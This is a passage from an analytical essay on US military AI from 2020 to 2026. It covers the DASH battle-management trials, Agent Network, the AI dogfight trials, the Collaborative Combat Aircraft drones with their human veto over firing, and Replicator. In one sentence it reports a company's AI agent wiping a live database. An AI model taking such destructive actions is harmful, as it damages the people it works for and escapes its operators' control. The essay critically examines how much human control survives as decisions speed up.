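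Four companies and a military team built tools for DASH 1, and American and Canadian battle managers tried them. The battle managers had to judge which actions were "possible, permissible, and desirable" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Software can check whether an action is possible, and perhaps whether it is permissible, but judging whether it is desirable is much closer to a commander's job.

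The battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Because they always used the tools second, practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not a sevenfold gain in speed. The error rate with the tools was about the same as for people alone, which the team's leader called "not bad for a week's worth of coding".

Six companies and a military team took part in DASH 2. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) A person who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check one company's output. In practice, a battle manager could look only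 at the options the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter at least as much as the person's choice among them.

According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as humans, and a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. So 30% of that tool's recommendations were invalid during the test.

Press reports focused more on the mistakes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than people, but that not all of them would have worked. That figure presumably compares plans per minute, because 10 seconds is only about a hundredth of 16 minutes. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that some plans used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative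 on the team, concluded that a person would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans.

The squadron commander who hosted the tests blamed missing data. He said the Air Force had not given the software any information about weather, which a person would have considered automatically (DefenseScoop, *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, 2025). That mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. But a planning tool's designers can't list everything that an experienced officer considers automatically, and a war will raise things that no test included.

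In DASH 3, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, and the best tool's plans were valid twice as often as the human planners'. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no "hallucinations", false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. Breaking Defense called this a stark contrast to other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software had made subtle errors.

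The comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley doesn't report how the average tool or the best crew did. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 therefore didn't properly test whether the tools still made the mistake from DASH 2. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point.

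Even with these reservations, the gain in speed is too large to dismiss. The experiments are good evidence of what Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation, since people did better with the software than without it. But the Air Force has published no comparison of the software alone with the software and a person together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the people improved the machine's plans. Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, but people whose own plans were valid less than half the time in DASH 3 might not spot the few bad ones in a list that was 97% good.

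In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger test, MASH, that linked all three decisions. One company's program could list possible actions, a second company's could match weapons to them, and a third's could build the plans. Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, but could finish five or six in that time with the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* concluded that the tools could significantly improve command and control.

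Henley's account of MASH gives no error rates, which matter more when the tools are linked. If each of three programs were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, about 27% of the finished plans would contain a mistake. A person checking only the final plan might not notice that the first program had left out the best action.

A Space Force officer led the crew in a later round, which the U.S. Air Force described as a test of a faster way to acquire such software. By then the Air Force seemed fairly sure it wanted the tools.

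### What commanders received

Commanders still didn't have a joint network. The department added allies to the plan in 2023 and renamed it Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. It requested more than $1.4 billion for the plan in its 2025 budget, but GAO found in April 2025 that the department had no framework to guide the spending or measure progress. The services and regional commands were building their own systems, and officials at several commands couldn't explain how their work fit the plan. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful.

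Many of the obstacles had little to do with AI. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, for instance, but it can't put them on the same network until they agree to share with each other. Intelligence agencies label much of their data as off limits to foreigners, and the labels are hard to change later. Some officials also feared becoming dependent on the single contractor whose AI software the Pentagon was using in its experiments.

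Three months later, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) also reported mixed results. It found progress in sharing information with allies, but no clear standards for what the Air Force's connecting system had to do before its first release or when complete. In 2026, GAO raised concerns about the schedule of the Army's new command system. According to DefenseScoop, the Army replied that the problem no longer limited it and sought nearly $4 billion to continue.

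Smaller projects did better. About every three months, the Pentagon's AI office holds an experiment that connects existing systems using live data. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that after adopting software from one of these experiments, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officers believed advanced AI could raise that number to 5,000.

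One officer reviewing targets around the clock would have about 26 minutes for each of 55 targets a day, but only 17 seconds for each of 5,000. Ten officers sharing the 5,000 would have just under three minutes per target. The force creates this time pressure itself by choosing how many targets to attack. A commander could relieve it by assigning more reviewers or attacking fewer targets, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has neither option.

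### "Speed wins"

In a six-page AI strategy signed on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". The Department of War (2026) wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use *alignment* to mean whether a system pursues what its users intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he accepted that some military AI would misbehave, but he may have meant only that offices should stop waiting for one another to agree. The rest of the memo fits either reading, because it lists testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring as sources of "blockers" to eliminate. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth also told the department to buy AI without usage limits that might restrict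 lawful military applications.

Work and the commission asked whether a person can decide quickly enough in battle, whereas Hegseth was mostly concerned with how quickly the department adopts AI. The memo asserts that being slow is riskier but offers no evidence, and which risk is greater surely depends on the system. A payroll assistant would do little harm if it were late or flawed, but a flawed targeting assistant could kill the wrong people, and a late one could leave American troops outmatched.

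Faster adoption can still weaken human control in battle. The memo requires that new commercial models reach troops within 30 days of public release. An officer whose software changes every month has little chance to learn its typical mistakes, as the winning chess amateurs did with their programs.

Agent Network is the strategy's project for command decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's former AI center, told Breaking Defense in *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* that he was "cynical about execution" of the reorganization that accompanied the strategy. But the department launched Agent Network quickly, in June 2026, with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

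The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The main contractors it names are Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer firm. The department promised that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that it would be rigorously tested, but gave no accuracy figures.

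Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported some doubts about agents. Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, had argued that a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to agents, which can produce more text to work through a problem or pass the calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, said he had seen them complete weeks of analysis in an afternoon. He worried more about confident agents that nobody supervises, and mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

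A defense official outside the program told Defense One that many offices were letting people build their own agents, and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. If so, a commander may not know which agents contributed to an option or how reliable they have been.

### Choosing from the menu

Robert Work did not object to software giving commanders a list of options, and generals have always chosen among plans that their staffs prepared. JADC2's software mostly replaces that staff work, so on this view the commander's job has hardly changed.

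But a general can ask a human staff why there is no submarine on the list, and somebody will usually know. When the list comes from several programs that pass their results to one another, there may be nobody who has considered the question. To make up for this, a commander needs other sources of information, permission to reject the whole list, and enough time to use both. The people who caught the weather error, for example, had information that the software lacked.

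The commander's time to consider options is the hardest of these to protect. Suppose a staff takes 19 minutes to prepare options and the commander takes 5 to consider them, about a fifth of the total. If software prepares the options in 1 minute, the same 5 minutes become five-sixths of the total, and anyone who wants a faster decision will want to shorten them.

Work hoped that people would use the time machines saved to think. Sochia's team used it to handle more taskings, but at five or six an hour they still had about ten minutes for each. In that time a battle manager can check the weather, ask about the submarine or reject the plan, and one who does so is the decision-maker Work had in mind. An officer who approves a target every 17 seconds has the same formal authority but, even if free of automation bias, has time to do little except accept the software's ranking.

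The department could find out which of these it is getting by recording how often officers reject the software's first choice and how often they are right to do so. Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not for a record of these rejections.

By late 2026 the Pentagon had begun to delegate the search for targets and the drafting of options to software, though its official position was still that commanders make every targeting decision. The main argument for the change was the need to decide and act faster than an adversary, reinforced by the hope of handling many more targets. The change kept the formal requirement for a person's approval but reduced how much of the decision that person makes.

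## Uncrewed wingmen, from AlphaDogfight to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A fighter pilot at close range may have only a second or two to make a decision, while a general choosing among plans may have several minutes. That makes air combat a hard test of what Work called human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems share a mission. The Air Force's main attempt at such teaming is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a program to build armed, jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Some of the groundwork came from experiments that set AI against pilots instead of pairing them.

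### Five fights in a simulator

DARPA wanted to automate dogfighting, in which fighters maneuver against each other within sight. For its AlphaDogfight Trials, eight companies each spent less than a year training an AI agent to fly a simulated F-16. In the final in August 2020, the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat its rivals and then beat an experienced pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

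The pilot, known by his call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently finished the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He lasted longer in each successive round but never hit the agent's aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

Part of the agent's advantage came from the setup. It had perfect information, which no pilot gets in combat, and Banger flew from a virtual seat with an imitation control stick, according to C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020). Both sides could use only guns. Air Force training rules bar pilots from passing within 500 feet of an opponent and restrict their firing angles. Banger had built his habits around those rules, which the agent did not have to follow.

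Some of these advantages might carry over to a real war. Software reacts faster than a person in any setting, and an air force might well let a drone pass closer than 500 feet because nobody is aboard. But the agent would no longer have perfect information, and it had relied on accurate shooting. C4ISRNET reported that it often made the basic mistake of turning toward where it expected its opponent to go, then recovered because its aim was so good.

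Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the program, hoped that an agent would eventually handle tasks like dogfighting while the pilot on board acted as a "battle manager" for several aircraft. The trials suggested that software could handle the dogfighting, but they included no human-machine teams, so they didn't test whether a pilot could manage several aircraft.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents flew it in 21 tests between December 2022 and September 2023, and for two weeks that September it fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, as Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and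 DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

The AI flew the aircraft while two safety pilots in the cockpit monitored it and switched between agents. The pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated runs that rewarded them for correct actions. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but no rules stopped them from overstressing the aircraft. Engineers added those rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. According to reports from 2020, however, Heron's agent stayed within the forces a real F-16 can withstand, so the accounts differ somewhat on how unrealistic the early victories were.

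The Air Force classified the results of the 2023 dogfights. Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as Secretary of the Air Force. In 2016, as the Pentagon's weapons buyer, he had doubted that human-machine teams would stay ahead. During the flight, he chose when the AI took over. It then maneuvered against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience and simulated firing short-range missiles or the gun. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*. VOA's *US Air Force leader takes AI-controlled fighter jet ride* added that some versions of the AI were beating human pilots.

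A change from 5–0 to about even would be expected if the simulator had given the software an advantage, though the agents and pilots were different. An even result is still impressive for software in one of the hardest kinds of flying. But the other aircraft was known to be the opponent, so the agents didn't have to work out whether it was hostile, which is the most important judgment in real combat.

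### Two aircraft and a replaceable pilot

The Air Force is buying two designs in the first batch of CCA, called Increment 1: the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Prototypes have a Y in front of the name. The Air Force announced in August 2025 that the Vengeance had begun flight testing, and the Fury followed in October. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the program, said at a February 2026 panel that both companies had gone from contract to first flight in less than 18 months (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026).

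Each drone carries flight autonomy software, which keeps it safely in the air, and mission autonomy software, which supplies the tactics. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the drones, described mission autonomy at the same panel as "essentially the pilot in the seat". A government-owned technical standard keeps the two separate, so the Air Force can replace one company's mission software with another's. In February 2026, a Fury switched from Shield AI's mission software to a second program in flight.

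From what the Air Force has described, a mission might go like this:

1. Maintenance crews launch the drone, and air traffic controllers or its own software manage its departure.
2. A fighter pilot takes charge of it and sends an order from a tablet over a data link. The order states what the pilot wants done, such as searching the airspace ahead.
3. The mission software works out how to do it, and the flight software moves the controls.
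4. The drone reports what it is doing, so that the pilot can check that it understood.
5. If the pilot orders a shot, the software carries out the steps of launching the missile.

Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describe the drones as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown". The slides also show several controllers with different roles, so the person in charge can change during a flight.

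That person need not be in the air either. In a test that General Atomics announced in May 2026, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an older drone, the Avenger, far beyond the horizon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* considers whether it is better to direct the drones from the air or from the ground. An officer on the ground has more attention to spare, but a longer communications link gives the enemy more opportunity to jam it.

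### Orders and missile tests

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months ahead of schedule. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the program would buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, and the service intended to eventually field about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first Fury built in Ohio had left Anduril's production line by the end of July. In September the plan grew to at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Pentagon pursued cheaper, expendable drones through other programs.

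The only available budget figure is less certain. *Manned-unmanned teaming*, an encyclopedia article, puts planned spending at more than $8.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, but this figure may not reflect the larger order.

The Air Force is choosing the software more slowly. Six companies may supply mission autonomy, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) won funding for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The service expects to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, a year after it ordered the aircraft. Its contracts let it withhold part of the license fee if pilots are unhappy with the software. Ordering the aircraft first is less risky because the software is replaceable, but it means nobody yet knows which program will direct most of the first drones in combat.

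Weapons tests began early in 2026, when the prototypes carried inert missiles so that engineers could check the aircraft's handling and data link. In July a Fury fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert and the target was digital, a spokesperson said (Air Force Times, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November a Vengeance fired at a digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Carrying missiles inside helps keep the aircraft hard to see on radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

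These tests are good evidence that the drones can launch a missile on human command, but like the X-62A flights, they provide no evidence about the ability to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones.

### Who authorizes a shot

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July test in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it said that "the decision to release any weapon system remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the drone "at all times". It also said that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons". This policy is stricter than the Pentagon's general policy, which has never required a person in the loop.

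In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said the tests showed that the drones could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". How well this fits the policy depends on the parameters.

Suppose a pilot marks one enemy fighter on the tablet and orders an attack. The drone moves into range and decides when to fire. Under Directive 3000.09 the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the target. Now suppose the pilot tells the drone to attack any aircraft of a certain type that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes. The pilot has again defined the parameters but, as with Work's list of ship types, the directive would class the weapon as autonomous. It would then normally need senior review and approval before development and again before fielding.

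The Air Force's promise seems to rule out the second arrangement, and White probably meant the first. But an official who wanted to permit the second could argue that the pilot had already decided to release the weapon when setting the conditions. Work made nearly the same argument in 2021 about activating weapons that find their own targets. The policy would be clearer if it explicitly required the operator to choose each target.

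The policy also makes no provision for a lost link, although an operator can't command a drone "at all times" if it receives no signals. In 2022 the Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* urged the Air Force to develop "comm-out" contingency plans, but the service's announcements of its weapons tests describe none. Taken literally, the Air Force's promise means that a drone out of contact may not fire, because nobody can give it permission. It could fly home, keep scouting or wait for another controller to reach it. The hard case is a drone that loses contact just after receiving an order to attack, because the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

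A rule against firing without a link would give the enemy a strong reason to jam the link. A few successful jammers could keep a whole formation of armed drones from firing. Commanders would then face pressure to authorize shots in advance.

### Kendall's case against the person in the loop

Kendall based his argument on speed, telling the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" (quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*). He said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene. At the same event, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's top officer, said the future was "going to be about human-machine teaming" and that the CCA program would bring it about.

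The two could be reconciled on letting a drone fly itself, but less easily on the decision to fire, because a supervisor who would lose by intervening can do little but watch. Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame* (2024) reports that Kendall also affirmed a policy of "meaningful human control of the application of force" in July 2024. He said this left a "gray space", including how certain one must be that something is a threat before committing a weapon. People could set that level of certainty before a flight and leave the rest to the software. That would be a form of human control, but a looser one than the Air Force promised in 2026, under which the operator decides whether to release the weapon.

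As in 2016, Kendall expected rivals to worry less about civilian deaths, but he thought accountability was the bigger problem. If a drone broke the law of war, the person at fault might be its user, designer or tester, or a commander, and he wanted the military to decide how to assign responsibility.

His evidence for the claim about speed is mixed. By his own account, a human pilot fought the AI to a draw five months after he said that a person in the loop would lose, and they were fighting at close range, where reaction time matters most. The software has presumably improved since then, but the drones' first missile is designed for longer ranges, where the delay from keeping a person in the loop matters less.

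Two aircraft 40 kilometers apart, each flying toward the other at 300 meters per second, would meet in about 67 seconds, though a missile would cover the distance sooner. If a pilot takes 5 seconds to approve a shot, the gap shrinks by 3 kilometers, which matters but is often tolerable. If he takes 30 seconds because he is dodging a missile himself, it shrinks by 18 kilometers, and with four drones requesting permission at once, the last may wait even longer. Kendall's warning is therefore more convincing for a busy pilot with several wingmen than for a single decision. Some of the problem comes from the number of drones and the pilot's workload, which a second controller could relieve.

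After leaving office, Kendall made a different argument, based on accuracy. He told a think-tank audience in July 2026 that once AI is better than people at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He said the military must first be confident of the AI, test it thoroughly and show that it beats people at their best.

His example was a shooting range where a rifleman decides which pop-up targets to hit. Software might well do this perfectly, but the targets are designed to be recognizable. In the air, a much better test would be an airliner with a broken transponder or a friendly jet off its planned course, and the published experiments have not included such a case.

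### Partner, supervisor or commander

In centaur chess, the person and the machine worked on the same decision and corrected each other. A CCA pilot mostly sets a task instead and leaves the drone to work out how to do it, much as a flight leader does with a human wingman. The main difference is that a flight leader can trust a human wingman to judge whether a shot is lawful, while the Air Force does not give the drone that authority.

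The pilot is also a supervisor, at least for now. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) draws on his experience as a CCA test pilot. *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals*, a summary of his article, describes a flight in which the AI had only to hold an altitude and airspeed and stay inside a boundary. It made a wrong turn, and he sent it onto a planned heading to avoid a possible collision. He argues that existing manuals don't teach operators to tell a malfunction from a clever but unexpected maneuver. This turn was fairly easy to judge because the task was simple. In a fight, a sudden turn might be an error or the best move available, and the pilot would have seconds to decide which.

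Jensen said that managing other aircraft as well as one's own formation already imposes a high mental burden, though he expected better software to reduce it. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that early users wanted as much information and detailed control as possible but asked for less as they gained confidence. That may be a sensible response to reliable software, but it could equally be the start of automation bias, and the Air Force would need to plant errors in training flights to find out. Jensen also hoped companies could deliver a fix overnight, which means a pilot might find that a wingman behaves differently from the day before.

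The pilot is therefore best described as a commander who keeps a veto over weapons and whose supervisory duties will probably shrink. This role is close to that of the mission commander Work imagined directing a swarm. The published tests do not show whether a fighter and its wingmen fight better than the same drones alone, because they set AI against pilots or checked that drones obey orders.

By December 2026 the Air Force had delegated flying and much of the tactics to software, but a person still decided whether to fire. The promise of cheaper, more numerous aircraft that could take risks without endangering a pilot influenced that delegation more than Kendall's argument about speed, which had not changed the official rule on firing.

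## Replicator and its successors, 2023–2026

A fighter pilot with two or three robot wingmen can still give each its own task, much as Robert Work imagined. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old job of Deputy Secretary of Defense, set a goal of fielding thousands of autonomous drones and boats that commanders could accept losing. Giving each one its own task would be harder with that many.

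### "Small, smart, cheap and many"

Hicks announced the initiative, called Replicator, at an industry conference on August 28, 2023. According to Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems*, the Pentagon would field autonomous systems in "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. It called these systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks thought the military was too slow to add small, cheap ships and aircraft, though she did not want to abandon large, expensive ones.

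*Move Fast and Scale* (2026) is an insiders' history of the initiative by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. Replicator's main aim was to get weapons from working prototype to mass production, a step at which many promising ones had failed. Hicks also remembered that the Air Force had been slow to accept the Predator and that the Navy's plan for a carrier-based strike drone had been reduced to a plan for an uncrewed tanker. She therefore told few people about Replicator before the speech, to prevent anyone from weakening it.

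The armed services bought the systems for Replicator, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, coordinated the work. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years but had no new office or budget line of its own. Officials saved time by working in parallel on steps they usually took in sequence. For example, they held one secure call to confirm that a drone met a commander's need, instead of passing a memo from office to office.

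The Pentagon kept most of the details secret so that China would not learn them. Chinese state television covered the initiative within days and put a hologram of Hicks in its studio, but Chinese commentators called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Hicks and Sherman think their words "touched a nerve". They may be right, but propaganda is poor evidence of what Chinese planners believe, and a secret arsenal can deter those planners only if they believe it exists.

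### From better people to more machines

Robert Work expected the United States to beat China and Russia with better people, whose decisions machines would support. Kathleen Hicks, by contrast, focused on matching China's numbers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, she listed China's advantages as more ships, missiles and people, and promised to answer with "mass of our own".

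At an August 2025 event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said that America's technological lead was shrinking and China could build faster, so autonomy "became a way to make yourself bigger than you are". He said the aim was to let service members cover more ground, not to replace them. Hicks had likewise promised systems that would "empower our warfighters, not overpower or undercut their abilities".

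The quality of American personnel was still part of the case for Replicator, but it mattered much less than it had in Robert Work's case for the Third Offset. Work's strategy relied on human-machine teams outperforming machines acting alone, and experiments have mostly not found that they do. Replicator didn't rely on this, because a thousand cheap drones may stop an invasion fleet even if their operators add nothing to the software's performance.

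But China is also better placed to build drones, which weakens the argument from numbers. At a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senator Roger Wicker said that Chinese firms had captured more than 90% of the world's nonmilitary market for small drones (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Owen West, a Pentagon adviser, told the same hearing that the department had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a type of small drone that cost adversaries about $500.

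Replicator did not require the United States to match China drone for drone. In a second speech in September 2023, Hicks said such systems could "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor", according to the Department of Defense. Sinking landing craft in the Taiwan Strait is easier than controlling the strait. This is deterrence by denial, which Work also wanted, so Replicator resembled the Third Offset more in its strategy than in the role it gave people.

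T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase at DIU, doubted that the armed forces had accepted this strategy. He said at Brookings that Ukraine had shown large numbers of drones to be very good at keeping an enemy out of an area, but that almost nobody in the American military saw that as their main job. In his view, the armed forces wanted superiority and treated cheap drones as an addition to everything else they were buying.

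Officials insisted in 2023 that people would always be in control, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Experts he interviewed thought faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

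### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023 and a second in mid-2024. The Pentagon named only some of them, including two loitering munitions, drones that circle until they have a target and then crash into it. The Army got the Switchblade 600, and the Marines got the Altius-600, which is from the same family as the Anduril drone whose operator is hard to classify as in or on the loop. The Army also received small reconnaissance drones, and the Navy used Replicator to buy uncrewed boats and software to make them swarm. An Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper was still in development.

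Allen's favorite day on the job was in May 2025, when an Army brigade commander visited the office. The commander reported that modern drones had become some of the brigade's most lethal weapons, though it had owned none a year earlier. His staff then spent about an hour describing the drones' remaining problems.

By the time Allen left that summer, the military had received "hundreds" of Replicator drones and had thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished", but Hicks had promised to field multiple thousands, not just order them. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the military had received fewer than half of them about two months before the deadline.

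Replicator did not catch up in time to meet its deadline, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Hicks and Sherman write that the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the deadline. They suggest the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which describes progress but does not claim that the work was finished.

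Even the full number would have been small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Defense One reports that Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025. Allen thought American ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator delivered. The stronger argument for Replicator is that it put modern drones in units that had none.

### Why it fell short

The Defense One opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* is much harsher. It describes drones that had persistent technical faults and were too slow and expensive to build, some of them unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. It also criticizes the lack of a dedicated budget line, which forced officials to keep moving money from other programs, and the failure to buy software that could command large mixed swarms.

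Hicks and Sherman deliberately kept Replicator's money inside the services' own programs, because Senate appropriators preferred that and because they thought the services would drop a program that somebody else ran. But their plan assumed that Congress would pass budgets on roughly the usual schedule. The 2024 budget was six months late, and for 2025 Congress extended the previous year's funding instead of passing a regular defense appropriation.

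The shortfall came partly from a risk the Pentagon took on new systems. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-ranking official, told the Brookings audience that the team bought some systems that were ready for mass production and some new ones that might not be. Some of the new purchases did not work out within two years, though she expected them to matter later. The Pentagon was trying both to reach a target number and to bring in new manufacturers, and the two goals conflicted.

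Kumar thought software was the harder problem. He recalled that "we all went to hardware" when Hicks promised thousands of systems, but a commander can't do much with thousands of drones that don't work together. DIU first spent about six months gathering the test and operational data that developers needed, because it was scattered across the department. Tests of the coordination software, which involved "blowing up some boats", were still under way in August 2025.

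Software problems meant that delivering more drones would not have been enough, though they don't explain why factories delivered too few. Kumar said that the technology becomes much more complex in groups of more than about 30 systems, and that controlling groups of different kinds of vehicles was not yet possible.

### A new group and a very large request

Replicator's drone work moved in 2025 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. A second phase of Replicator, for shooting down enemy drones, went to a separate task force. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, described its purpose in a written statement to the Senate. In *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026) cited Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own funding, purchasing and training. He argued that Russia had gained its advantage by organizing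 for drone warfare, not just by owning drones. He also said that Rubicon had sped up Russia's kill chain.

Marks had a point about organization, since Replicator depended on the personal attention of one deputy secretary. But his 2026 example of a Russian drone unit as something to learn from also shows how much thinking had changed since 2015, when Work cited Russia's ambitions for robots as a sign that authoritarian states distrusted their people.

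DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, an increase of roughly 24,000%, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027, base budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested, and dependent on a separate bill |

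About 98% of the request depends on a reconciliation bill, a spending bill that a party with a narrow Senate majority can pass without the other party's votes. Breaking Defense called this a gamble and judged later reconciliation bills unlikely because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in the midterms. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027.

The $54.6 billion is therefore an amount the Pentagon wanted but did not have. The increase is also smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and brings them under joint oversight for the first time. Some of that work would have appeared elsewhere in earlier budgets. DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. The $1 billion in the base budget alone would still be more than four times what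 the group received the year before.

Congress had already provided substantial funding through the reconciliation law of July 2025. Wicker told the hearing that the law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones. Hicks and Sherman found a $500 million item that closely matched Replicator's aims. They estimate from their knowledge of the budget that the law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into the kinds of systems Replicator had bought.

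Some of this money went to Drone Dominance, a separate program for small attack drones that troops can carry. In March 2026 its manager, Travis Metz, was about to order 30,000 of them after a two-week contest at Fort Benning, for delivery within five months. That order was probably several times larger than Replicator's entire goal.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

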